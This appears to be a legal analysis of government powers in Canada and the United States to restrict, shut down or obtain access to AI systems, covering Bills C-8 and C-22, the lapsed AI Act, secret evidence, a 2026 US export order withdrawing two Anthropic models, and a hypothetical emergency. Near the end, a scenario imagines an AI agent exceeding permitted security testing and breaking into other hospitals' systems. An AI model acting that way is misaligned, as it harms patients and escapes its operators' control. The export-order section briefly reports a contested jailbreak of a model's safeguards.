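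Some output is probably nobody's expression. When an AI agent adjusts a factory's temperature or sends commands to another computer, it may convey no meaning to anyone. An order that disabled those functions but not conversation would be much harder to challenge under section 2(b) than a complete shutdown, which would also silence the student. Even a complete shutdown could be lawful if the government justified it under section 1.

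### Enforcing an order across the border

A Canadian court can uphold an order without being able to make a foreign company obey it. Courts in common law countries generally do not enforce another country's regulatory orders or penalties. If Clearview has no clients, offices or money in Canada, a commissioner has few ways to pressure it. Enforceability seems to have mattered to the company, which accepted restrictions in Illinois, where American courts could enforce them, but said it could not do the same for British Columbia.

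Clearview has also challenged a £7.5 million fine from Britain's privacy regulator, and the Court of Appeal in London was due to hear the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International rejected the idea that serving foreign police exempts the company from British law. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

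Canadian courts are willing to make orders with effects abroad. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because removing them only in Canada would not have worked. Google then went to a federal court in California, which held that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with an American law protecting internet companies. The following year, a British Columbia judge refused to change the injunction. The order still had some force despite the California ruling, because Google had Canadian advertisers and revenue at stake.

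Most large AI providers resemble Google more than Clearview in this respect. A provider with Canadian customers can block their access, and it has a commercial reason to obey an order. But blocking Canadian users will not remove a danger that comes from a model running on servers in Virginia. *Equustek* offers some support for a worldwide order, but that order regulated search results in a private dispute, and the court left Google free to ask for changes if obeying would break another country's law. A Canadian order to switch off an American model everywhere would interfere far more with the United States, whose courts would be very unlikely to help enforce it.

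## Cyber security, lawful access and AI bills: powers to direct providers without an emergency

A minister who wanted to act against an AI system in December 2026 would probably look for an ordinary statute before considering the Emergencies Act, as the cabinet did with TikTok and Hikvision. In June, Parliament gave the government new powers over telecommunications companies, and it is close to passing a bill on police access to electronic services. Parliament has not passed a general law for ordering AI systems to stop, though a bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have created one.

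| Law or bill | Status | Who can receive an order | What the government must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act, as amended by Bill C-8 | In force | Telecommunications companies | On reasonable grounds, that the order is necessary to secure the telecommunications system and reasonable given the threat |
| Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act, also from Bill C-8 | Now law, but not in force on 21 June 2026 | Operators of designated vital services | On reasonable grounds, that the order is necessary to protect a critical cyber system |
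| Bill C-22, on lawful access | Senate passed it with changes on 3 December 2026; back in the House of Commons | Electronic service providers | In the Senate's version, that each obligation is necessary and proportionate |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 | Lapsed in January 2025 | People responsible for high-impact AI systems | On reasonable grounds, that use of the system creates a serious risk of imminent harm |

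### What Bill C-8 lets the government order

Bill C-8, *An Act respecting cyber security, amending the Telecommunications Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), became law on 15 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) presented it as protection for the networks and essential services that people rely on. The first part of the Act lets the government give orders to the companies that run phone and internet networks.

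The GIC can ban those companies from using a named supplier's products, or make them remove equipment already installed. The industry minister has a longer list of powers under section 15.2 of the Government of Canada's *Telecommunications Act* (1993). She can attach conditions to a product, block an upgrade, demand a security plan, or direct a company "to do a specified thing or refrain from doing a specified thing". After consulting the public safety minister, she can also forbid a company from serving "any specified person".

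A business that offers a chatbot over the internet is probably not a telecommunications service provider, so the minister could not use these powers to order it to switch off its model. But she could order carriers to stop serving it. A chatbot business with a data centre in Canada might then lose its connection, which would have much the same effect as a shutdown order.

Any such order must protect the Canadian telecommunications system. Under the Act, a threat to that system can include technical actions that impede it, but not the effect of "lawful expression, persuasion or political debate". An AI agent breaking into phone networks would clearly be such a threat. A model that told someone how to make a nerve agent would not qualify, because the network carrying the answer would be working normally. A model that wrote persuasive political propaganda would not qualify either.

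The minister can suspend service to an individual only to meet a specified technical threat. A company does not have that protection.

Section 15.4 applies to AI providers more directly because it lets the minister require "any person" to hand over information that she reasonably believes is necessary to make or enforce an order. If officials suspected that a model was helping attackers get into Canadian networks, they could demand its developer's test results. The developer could designate trade secrets as confidential, but ministers, CSIS and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, could still share them with one another. The minister cannot use her order powers to make a telecommunications company intercept private communications or decrypt them.

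### The threshold and the safeguards

An earlier version of the text let the Governor in Council make an order if, in its "opinion", the order was necessary. The final wording requires it to believe this "on reasonable grounds", as a comparison by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) shows. Parliament made the same change to the Emergencies Act in 1988, and the new wording should make these orders easier to challenge too.

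The order must also be "reasonable in relation to the gravity" of the threat, both as a whole and in its detailed terms. This gives a challenger more to argue than the Investment Canada Act does. Suppose an AI provider's agent probed a carrier's systems, and the minister cut off the provider completely when the carrier could have blocked that agent's traffic. The provider could argue, without relying on the Charter, that the order went further than the statute allows.

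The Act words its tests for ministerial orders slightly differently, which might matter in court. For most orders, the minister must believe on reasonable grounds that the order is necessary. For an order cutting off service to someone, the Act requires that "there are reasonable grounds to believe" that it is necessary. Because the second wording does not mention the minister's belief, the Attorney General's argument in the convoy appeal that judges should review only the cabinet's belief in its grounds seems weaker there. But Parliament may not have intended the difference, and a court could well treat the two tests as the same.

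Before making an order, the GIC or the minister must consider its effects on the companies' operations and finances, on telecommunications services and on Canadians' privacy. The Act rules out compensation for financial losses, whereas the Emergencies Act provides for it. An order needs no vote in Parliament and has no automatic end date.

### Orders that nobody may mention

Either body's order can include a ban on revealing that the order exists. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2024), commenting on C-8's predecessor, Bill C-26, warned that a company might have to cut off a service abruptly without telling customers why, or might breach a contract and be unable to explain itself if the other party sued. The association wanted secrecy to be the exception.

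Parliament partly did this. The GIC or the minister must now consider whether secrecy is necessary, whether a narrower ban on disclosure would be enough, and how secrecy would affect government accountability. Within 90 days of a secret order, the minister must notify two national security oversight bodies, one made up of parliamentarians and the other of independent experts. The minister must also report each year on the number and nature of all orders.

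An AI provider dropped by a carrier might still not know that there was a government decision to challenge. The minister must normally send an order to any person named in it within seven days, but that duty does not apply to an order with a secrecy clause.

The Act also exempts these orders from the Statutory Instruments Act, which sets the usual rules for examining and publishing federal regulations. *Cybersecurity Will Not Thrive in Darkness*, a critique of Bill C-26, objected that a joint parliamentary committee could not check the legality of regulations made under that bill. Judicial review matters more without such a check. The official summary of C-8 lists rules for judicial review of telecommunications orders, so Parliament expected companies to go to court.

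### Directions to banks, pipelines and other vital services

The second part of Bill C-8 created the *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (Government of Canada, 2026). Once the Act is in force, the GIC can direct operators of designated vital services to take "any measure" to protect a critical cyber system, but only if it believes on reasonable grounds that the direction is necessary for that purpose. The services must be in areas that Parliament can regulate, such as banking and telecommunications.

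This power could restrict an AI system through its customers. If a bank let an AI agent move money and officials found that outsiders could hijack the agent, the GIC could direct the bank to disconnect it. The provider would lose a customer, and perhaps all its bank customers, without receiving an order. Directions under this part are automatically secret. An operator may disclose a direction only as far as it needs to comply, so the bank might tell the provider to disable the agent but not much more.

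The Governor in Council can add to the list of vital services, but it is doubtful that it could add a general-purpose AI service. The service has to be part of a business within federal authority, and most software companies are under provincial authority for most purposes. The government would have a better argument for adding a model that ran inside a phone network than one that helps students write essays.

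### Lawful access: from Bill C-2 to Bill C-22

"Lawful access" means police and intelligence agencies obtaining communications and data under legal authority, usually a warrant. The government first proposed new lawful access rules in June 2025, in Parts 14 and 15 of Bill C-2, a border security bill described in the law firm Fasken's *Bill C-2 Strong Borders Act Introduces Lawful Access and Data Disclosure Regime* (2025). It then moved many of the border and immigration measures into Bill C-12 and left lawful access out. After consulting opposition parties, experts and industry, it brought the lawful access proposals back as Bill C-22, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026).

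The *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) began in the House of Commons on 12 March 2026 and passed there on 18 June. The Senate passed it with amendments on 3 December, by 58 votes to 6, so it returned to the House and is not yet law.

The first part of the bill changes how police obtain data. For example, a judge could authorise an officer to ask a foreign company for subscriber information or for transmission data, such as the time and destination of a message. The Canadian Press's *A new Canadian bill would make it easier for police & CSIS* (2026) reports that this would include requests to AI chatbot companies.

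The second part would require some companies to build the technical means to answer such demands. The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026) explains that the existing duty comes from a 1995 licence condition and covers only voice telephone services. Police can get a warrant for messages held by other kinds of companies, but those companies need not have a system that can produce them. One supporter told the House that investigations had stalled because providers were "not unwilling but unable" to comply (openparliament.ca).

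### Would the bill cover AI providers?

Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Lawful Access Act, 2026 (Bill C-22)* (2026), an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the affected businesses as including internet and telecommunications companies, messaging services, cloud computing and "other software", where an AI provider would fit most easily. The 2025 version of the bill defined an electronic service broadly enough to include services that store or process information electronically for people in Canada, as a chatbot does with its users' questions.

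A covered provider would not automatically have to build anything. The government says it would use cabinet regulations and ministerial orders to impose the capability duties on "select" providers. A large chatbot company whose users discuss crimes with it would be more likely to be selected than a firm whose model sorts invoices.

Even with a capability order in place, police or CSIS would still need separate authority under the Criminal Code or the CSIS Act to obtain the data. The 2022 Economic Order, by contrast, required banks to report customers without a judge's approval. A capability order also would not let officials inspect a model's weights, test the model for dangerous abilities or shut it down.

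The bill's rules on metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its content, are harder to defend. They would let the government require companies to keep metadata so that police could request it later. A Senate amendment to limit this to data that companies already collect failed in committee. According to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026), an RCMP assistant commissioner told senators that every electronic service has metadata going through it, and that it "becomes problematic" if a company says collecting it does not fit its business model. A provider that promised to keep no record of its users' sessions might have to start keeping one. Geist's evidence to the Senate committee, *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026), calls mandatory retention constitutionally vulnerable and proposes removing it, or at least capping it at 30 days.

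### How the government would approve capability orders

Under the Intelligence Commissioner Act, a retired judge reviews certain security decisions before they take effect. Bill C-22 would amend the Act, apparently to give this commissioner a similar role over the minister's orders. A provider could also ask the Federal Court for judicial review, as with other federal decisions.

The scope of judicial review would depend on an amendment that senators added in committee by ten votes to two. It would require cabinet and the public safety minister to be satisfied that every obligation they impose is "necessary and proportionate". The government opposed the amendment, so the House may remove it. Geist reports in *No Compromise* (2026) that several police groups had also rejected the standard.

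If the minister ordered a small AI provider to store a year of session records, the amendment would let the provider point to the cost and ask the court why a month would not have been enough. Without the amendment, the provider could still challenge illogical reasons or bring a Charter claim, but it would lack its most direct argument. Geist, in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026), says that if the government rejects the test, it should explain which unnecessary or disproportionate obligations it wants to be able to impose. This is a little unfair, because a government can believe that all its orders will be proportionate and still not want to argue about each one in court. But other Canadian statutes already require something similar, including the one Parliament passed in June.

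Encryption was the other main dispute. Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed that the second part of the bill could never force a provider to decrypt information or weaken its protection. The Senate defeated the proposal 49 to 13. One opponent argued that the change would weaken lawful access and was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. The messaging service Signal has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

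The Canadian Bar Association's *Bill C-22, Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026) accepts that Canada has no comprehensive law requiring providers to be ready for interception. It disputes that police lack modern powers, since they can already intercept communications, search computers and compel companies to produce customer information. The evidence in these debates supports a narrower law than the government's. If a company can't answer a warrant, that is a good reason to make it build a system that can, but not obviously a reason to make it collect new data about everyone.

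### The AI law that lapsed

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Under section 17, a minister could have ordered the person responsible for a high-impact AI system to stop using it or making it available. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that using the system created "a serious risk of imminent harm", and could then have filed the order in the Federal Court, which would have enforced it like its own orders.

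This was much closer to a shutdown power than anything in C-8 or C-22, and it did not require a national emergency. But it had limits that a court could have enforced. The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. The harm also had to be imminent. A hospital system recommending fatal doses would easily have met this test, but the test would have been much harder to meet for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon in two years.

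The original bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to regulations. In November 2023 the government proposed a list that included systems used in hiring, health care, policing and the courts, with separate duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

Supporters, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted Parliament to act quickly because the technology was developing faster than the law. Civil society groups complained that the government had drafted the bill with little public consultation, and that the minister who would enforce it was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. Some businesses said its terms were too vague to plan around. The minister's double role matters especially for section 17, because a minister who had spent years courting an AI company might hesitate to shut down its main product. An independent regulator would avoid that problem but, as the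 Alberta ruling on health orders showed, would have to make the decision itself.

The bill lapsed, along with Bill C-26, when Prime Minister Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025. That June, the government reintroduced C-26 as C-8 but did not reintroduce the AI Act. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence, said at about the same time that he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits.

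### How ordinary powers affect the Emergencies Act

The Emergencies Act is a last resort, so each new power in ordinary law makes proclaiming an emergency harder to justify. If AI agents attacked Canadian phone networks in 2027, ministers would have to explain, in the reasons they gave at the time, why orders under C-8 were inadequate. They might have a good answer, for example that the attackers were also disabling provincial hospitals, which those orders could not protect.

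The lack of an AI law, by contrast, could strengthen a government's case for emergency powers. A government that faced a dangerous model from a Canadian-owned company could say, with some justification, that it had no ordinary power to stop it. The statutory test is whether existing law can deal with the danger, regardless of who is to blame if it can't. Ministers would still have to prove that the situation met the rest of the definition, including the required kind of security threat if they declared a public order emergency.

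A government with a suitable ordinary power has less reason to use the Emergencies Act. If it used the ordinary power, any court case would be about a different statute. C-8 also requires reasonable grounds, so the government would need the same quality of evidence, but it would have less to prove. It would have to show a threat to the telecommunications system and a reasonable response, without having to show a national emergency or consult the provinces.

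Using an ordinary power instead of declaring an emergency may be better for everyone if the power is narrow and the danger is real. An order that disconnects one hijacked system affects far fewer people than an emergency proclamation does. But a government might stretch an ordinary power to cover something Parliament never considered, such as using a network security power to remove a model it dislikes for other reasons. A judge could stop that if she could see why the government had acted.

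### Evidence the challenger cannot see

Government evidence about an AI threat may include intelligence reports, a foreign agency's warnings or test results that would help an attacker. Under section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act, the Attorney General can ask a designated Federal Court judge to keep such material secret. The judge considers whether the material is relevant, whether disclosure would injure national security, national defence or international relations, and, if so, whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. The judge can order the government to release all of it, part of it or a summary.

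The Federal Court of Appeal considered what should happen to the withheld material in *British Columbia Civil Liberties Association v. Attorney General of Canada* (2026), a ruling by Justice Gerald Heckman. The association had complained in 2014 that CSIS was collecting information about groups opposed to an oil pipeline. A review committee dismissed the complaint, and the association challenged the dismissal in court. A designated judge withheld much of the record from the association but ordered that the judge hearing the challenge receive all of it.

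The association argued that this denied it the right to know the case against it. It relied on *Al Rawi* (2011), in which the United Kingdom's Supreme Court held that only Parliament can authorise a judge to consider evidence that one side cannot see. It also argued that Canada's Parliament would not have needed to create an express procedure for this in 2024 if judges already had the power.

Heckman held that they had it. The Supreme Court of Canada had read section 38 flexibly in *R. v. Ahmad* (2011), a terrorism case, so that trial judges would know enough to protect a fair trial. Heckman saw no reason to treat judicial review differently. He agreed with an earlier ruling that courts should not uphold or overturn a decision just because the judge lacked information that the decision-maker had.

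Even after his ruling, the judge must consider whether it would be fair to decide the case on secret evidence before she does so. She must take account of the interests at stake, any summaries and whether a security-cleared lawyer could help her. Such a lawyer, called an amicus curiae, can test the government's claims. In the pipeline case, an amicus identified which redactions deserved a challenge, and the designated judge lifted the redactions on six paragraphs of the committee's report.

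The association's argument about the 2024 law was stronger than the result suggests. Heckman acknowledged that a Justice Department witness had told a parliamentary committee that the existing Act generally did not let courts consider protected information when deciding a case, the opposite of what the government argued in his court. This disagreement matters less for new cases, because the 2024 procedure, called a secure administrative review proceeding, expressly lets a judge rely on evidence the challenger has not seen, even if the challenger received no summary of it. The judge may appoint a special counsel to protect the challenger's interests in the closed hearing.

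This would help an AI provider, but perhaps less than a person on a no-fly list. Suppose the government's secret evidence is a test in which a model gave working instructions for a cyberattack. The provider's engineers might see that the testers had used an old version or removed its safeguards. A special counsel might miss this and be unable to ask the engineers about it, because in similar immigration proceedings such lawyers need the judge's permission to discuss the case with the client's side after seeing the secret material. With only a summary that "testing revealed dangerous capabilities," the engineers would have little to respond to. The provider should ask for the model version and the test conditions, which the government could often disclose without revealing the attack.

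### Cabinet confidences

Cabinet papers have stronger protection. Under section 39 of the Canada Evidence Act, a minister or the Clerk of the Privy Council can certify that a document is a cabinet confidence, and a court must refuse disclosure without examining the document. The Supreme Court held in *Babcock v. Canada* (2002) that judges can set aside a certificate if the document, as described, falls outside the protected categories or if the minister or Clerk misused the power. If the certificate stands, a special counsel does not see the document either.

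Who makes the order can therefore affect how much evidence reaches the court. Under C-8, both the GIC and the industry minister can make companies remove equipment. If the GIC makes the order, the reasons may be in a cabinet submission that nobody outside government can read. If the minister makes it, more of the record is likely to consist of departmental advice and technical assessments, which a judge can examine under section 38.

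Secrecy can also damage the government's case, as its redactions did in the convoy litigation. A government that shut down an AI system and claimed secrecy for its whole explanation would run the same risk. It would do better to give the court a separate statement of reasons, with enough technical detail to show why it thought the system was dangerous and why a lesser measure would not have worked.

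## The June 2026 United States order that withdrew two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, the United States Commerce Department sent a letter restricting two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Within hours the company had switched off both models for all users worldwide. The department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. No court ruled on the order. Anthropic did not challenge it, although the company was already suing the US government over the defence department's decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

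Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small group of users because of fears about cyberattacks. It had released Fable, a restricted version of Mythos, to the public only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

### A licence requirement that worked as a shutdown

The letter used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad and to whom. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

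The order allowed American citizens and permanent residents to keep using the models. But Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone's access. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some of the people it might have needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. These letters take effect at once,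 without public consultation, and the department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is doubtful that these provisions covered what the department did. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

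The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for an order that covered civilians, such as a dentist in Calgary.

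Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply-chain litigation, was more sympathetic to the government here. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the authority "plausible" and suggested that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That is probably the government's best argument, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

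### Two accounts of the danger

The letter did not specify the danger. The public heard the government's reasons mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and from an unnamed official. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner", reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). He said this gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The unnamed official, quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had damaged the government's trust.

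Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the order's standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

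The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. The White House called the order "a last resort", while Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum, no technical details and no genuine request to cooperate, according to CEPA, a think tank.

Both accounts of the jailbreak could be partly right. A method that found trivial bugs in a demonstration might find serious bugs in other software, particularly if it let users reach abilities that Anthropic had tried to block. But the government would need to show that, and it published no test results. Amazon's involvement also does little to show which account is right, because Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power but also competes with it.

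Some people suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. That suggests officials were worried about hacking abilities in general, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

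Four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the missing explanation in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether it had skipped a notice process that the 2018 Act requires, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A company would need much the same information to decide whether to comply, negotiate or sue.

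### Users in Canada and other countries

The order was meant to exclude foreigners, including Canadians. Americans lost the models too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Canadians would still have lost access.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose firm that makes software for lawyers, was one of the affected companies. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that its development team included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also lost access to the two models while evaluating them.

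The first easing of the order did little for Canadians. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at an American power company on the list could therefore use Mythos again, but Canadian power companies had to wait. Fable remained unavailable to everyone.

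An unnamed technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. The source had a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A Toronto hospital can protect itself against ordinary outages with contractual penalties, but those penalties would not restore the model if the provider's government had forbidden it to supply the service.

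### How the order ended

Legion sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the letter. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and asked the judge to set the order aside. It also planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, because "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained".

Anthropic did not join the case. When journalists asked about it, the company referred them to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. By then its staff were talking to officials every day.

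In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reported "significant progress" and said that appropriate safeguards were in place for the trusted partners. He added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later, the department lifted the remaining controls after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

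Legion then dropped its lawsuit. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the department can still send another company a similar letter based on the same reading of the law.

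### The supply-chain lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about contract terms. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, because the company thought Claude was not safe for either. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

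On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with it.

Two statutes let the department exclude a supplier in this way, and Hegseth used both. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, which it filed on the same day.

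| | Anthropic in California | Anthropic in Washington | Legion in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it challenged | The label under a defence procurement statute, and the wider bans | The label under a 2018 procurement security statute | The export-control letter |
| Filed | 9 March | 9 March | 23 June |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: judge blocked the measures | 8 April: court refused to suspend the label but sped up the case | None |
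| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one | None |
| Latest position | Observers expected the government to fight the ruling | Request for a rehearing still pending on 20 November | Legion dropped the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the label was arbitrary and outside the statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The record consisted of a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures.

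The memorandum's main concern was that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude after delivering it. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin contrasted this argument with the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the department had kept negotiating for a contract after imposing the measures. She held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction and to have the label set aside, but accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier.

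The appeal court in Washington was much more deferential. When it refused to suspend the second label, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, in the final ruling, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk that the statute covers.

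The rulings do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different statutes and the measures in California went much further. But the judges also differed in how closely they examined the government's reasons. Lin tested the stated fear against what officials had said and done, whereas the Washington majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

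### Why Anthropic sued over one measure and not the other

Part of the answer is that export orders are harder to challenge in court than procurement exclusions. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 procurement statute expressly lets an excluded company go to the Washington appeal court within 60 days. The Export Control Reform Act, by contrast, exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging federal agencies, which Anthropic used successfully in California. Where the exemption applies, a challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or breached the constitution, but cannot use the easier argument that the decision was arbitrary.

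The facts probably mattered more. In February the government wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions the company considered essential to its purpose, and Trump had said the government would never do business with it again, so there was little left to negotiate. In June the government wanted better safeguards and more cooperation over releases, which Anthropic could offer without abandoning a principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that independent testing showed to be too dangerous.

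Anthropic also had better evidence of a bad motive in the first dispute. Trump had publicly called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", which helped it prove retaliation. Lutnick's letter is easy to criticise for its lack of reasons, but it contains almost nothing that Anthropic could quote in court to show motive.

Timing was also a reason to settle. Lin blocked the supply-chain measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a court, and the Washington judges took almost a month to refuse a similar request. The export controls lasted 18 days. Even if Anthropic had sued immediately and found a judge as receptive as Lin, it might have recovered its models only about a day earlier, while fighting the officials who could restore them sooner.

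This gives the government considerable leverage over a provider. Anthropic could risk suing over military contracts because most of its business did not depend on them, but the June order took away its best products. A company in that position has good reason to accept conditions it might have defeated in court, and the public may never learn what it conceded.

The June order may continue to affect developers after it ends. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing. After June, a developer that declined to take part had to consider that it might receive a similar letter. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Four months after the executive order, the government had still not published the framework, so developers could not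 know exactly which models it covered.

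## Three emergency orders against an AI system, worked through Canadian law

Suppose that hospitals in Ontario, Manitoba and Nova Scotia lose access to their patient records in the same week, while card payments fail across the country for hours at a time. Investigators trace many of the attackers' commands to an AI system that runs from two data centres in Quebec. The provider, a Canadian-owned company, disputes this. It thinks criminals stole a copy of the model, are running it abroad and have disguised their traffic as the provider's.

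The cabinet considers three orders. A shutdown order would require the provider to switch the system off. An access order would require the provider to give the government the model, its weights and its logs, which record what users asked and what the system did. A restriction order would let only users on an approved list keep using the system.

No Canadian court has ruled on an order like these, so the answers are inferences from the Emergencies Act and the convoy rulings. The Supreme Court may change part of what those rulings established.

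### Accident, sabotage, coercion or war

Each kind of emergency in the Emergencies Act must have a particular cause, and in this example the cause is in dispute.

A public welfare emergency can involve "a breakdown in the flow of essential goods, services or resources", which describes the hospital and payment failures well. But the emergency must result from a natural event, a disease, or "accident or pollution", and the Act does not define an accident. If one of the provider's AI agents was testing a hospital's security with permission and went on to enter other hospitals' systems by itself, the government could reasonably call that an accident, because nobody intended it. A challenger would answer that the word appears in a list of physical disasters, and that Parliament was probably thinking of derailments and chemical spills. The government's reading seems better, since a software failure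 is an accident in the ordinary sense. That reading would not help the government if criminals had directed the attacks.

In *After the Freedom Convoy, What Is the Emergencies Act Actually For?*, an essay in *The Walrus*, Wark (2026) doubts that any government could use this part of the Act. He argues that if COVID-19 did not justify it, it is hard to imagine a crisis that would. But the provinces had public health laws ready for a pandemic, and they are less prepared for attacks that come through an AI system in another province.

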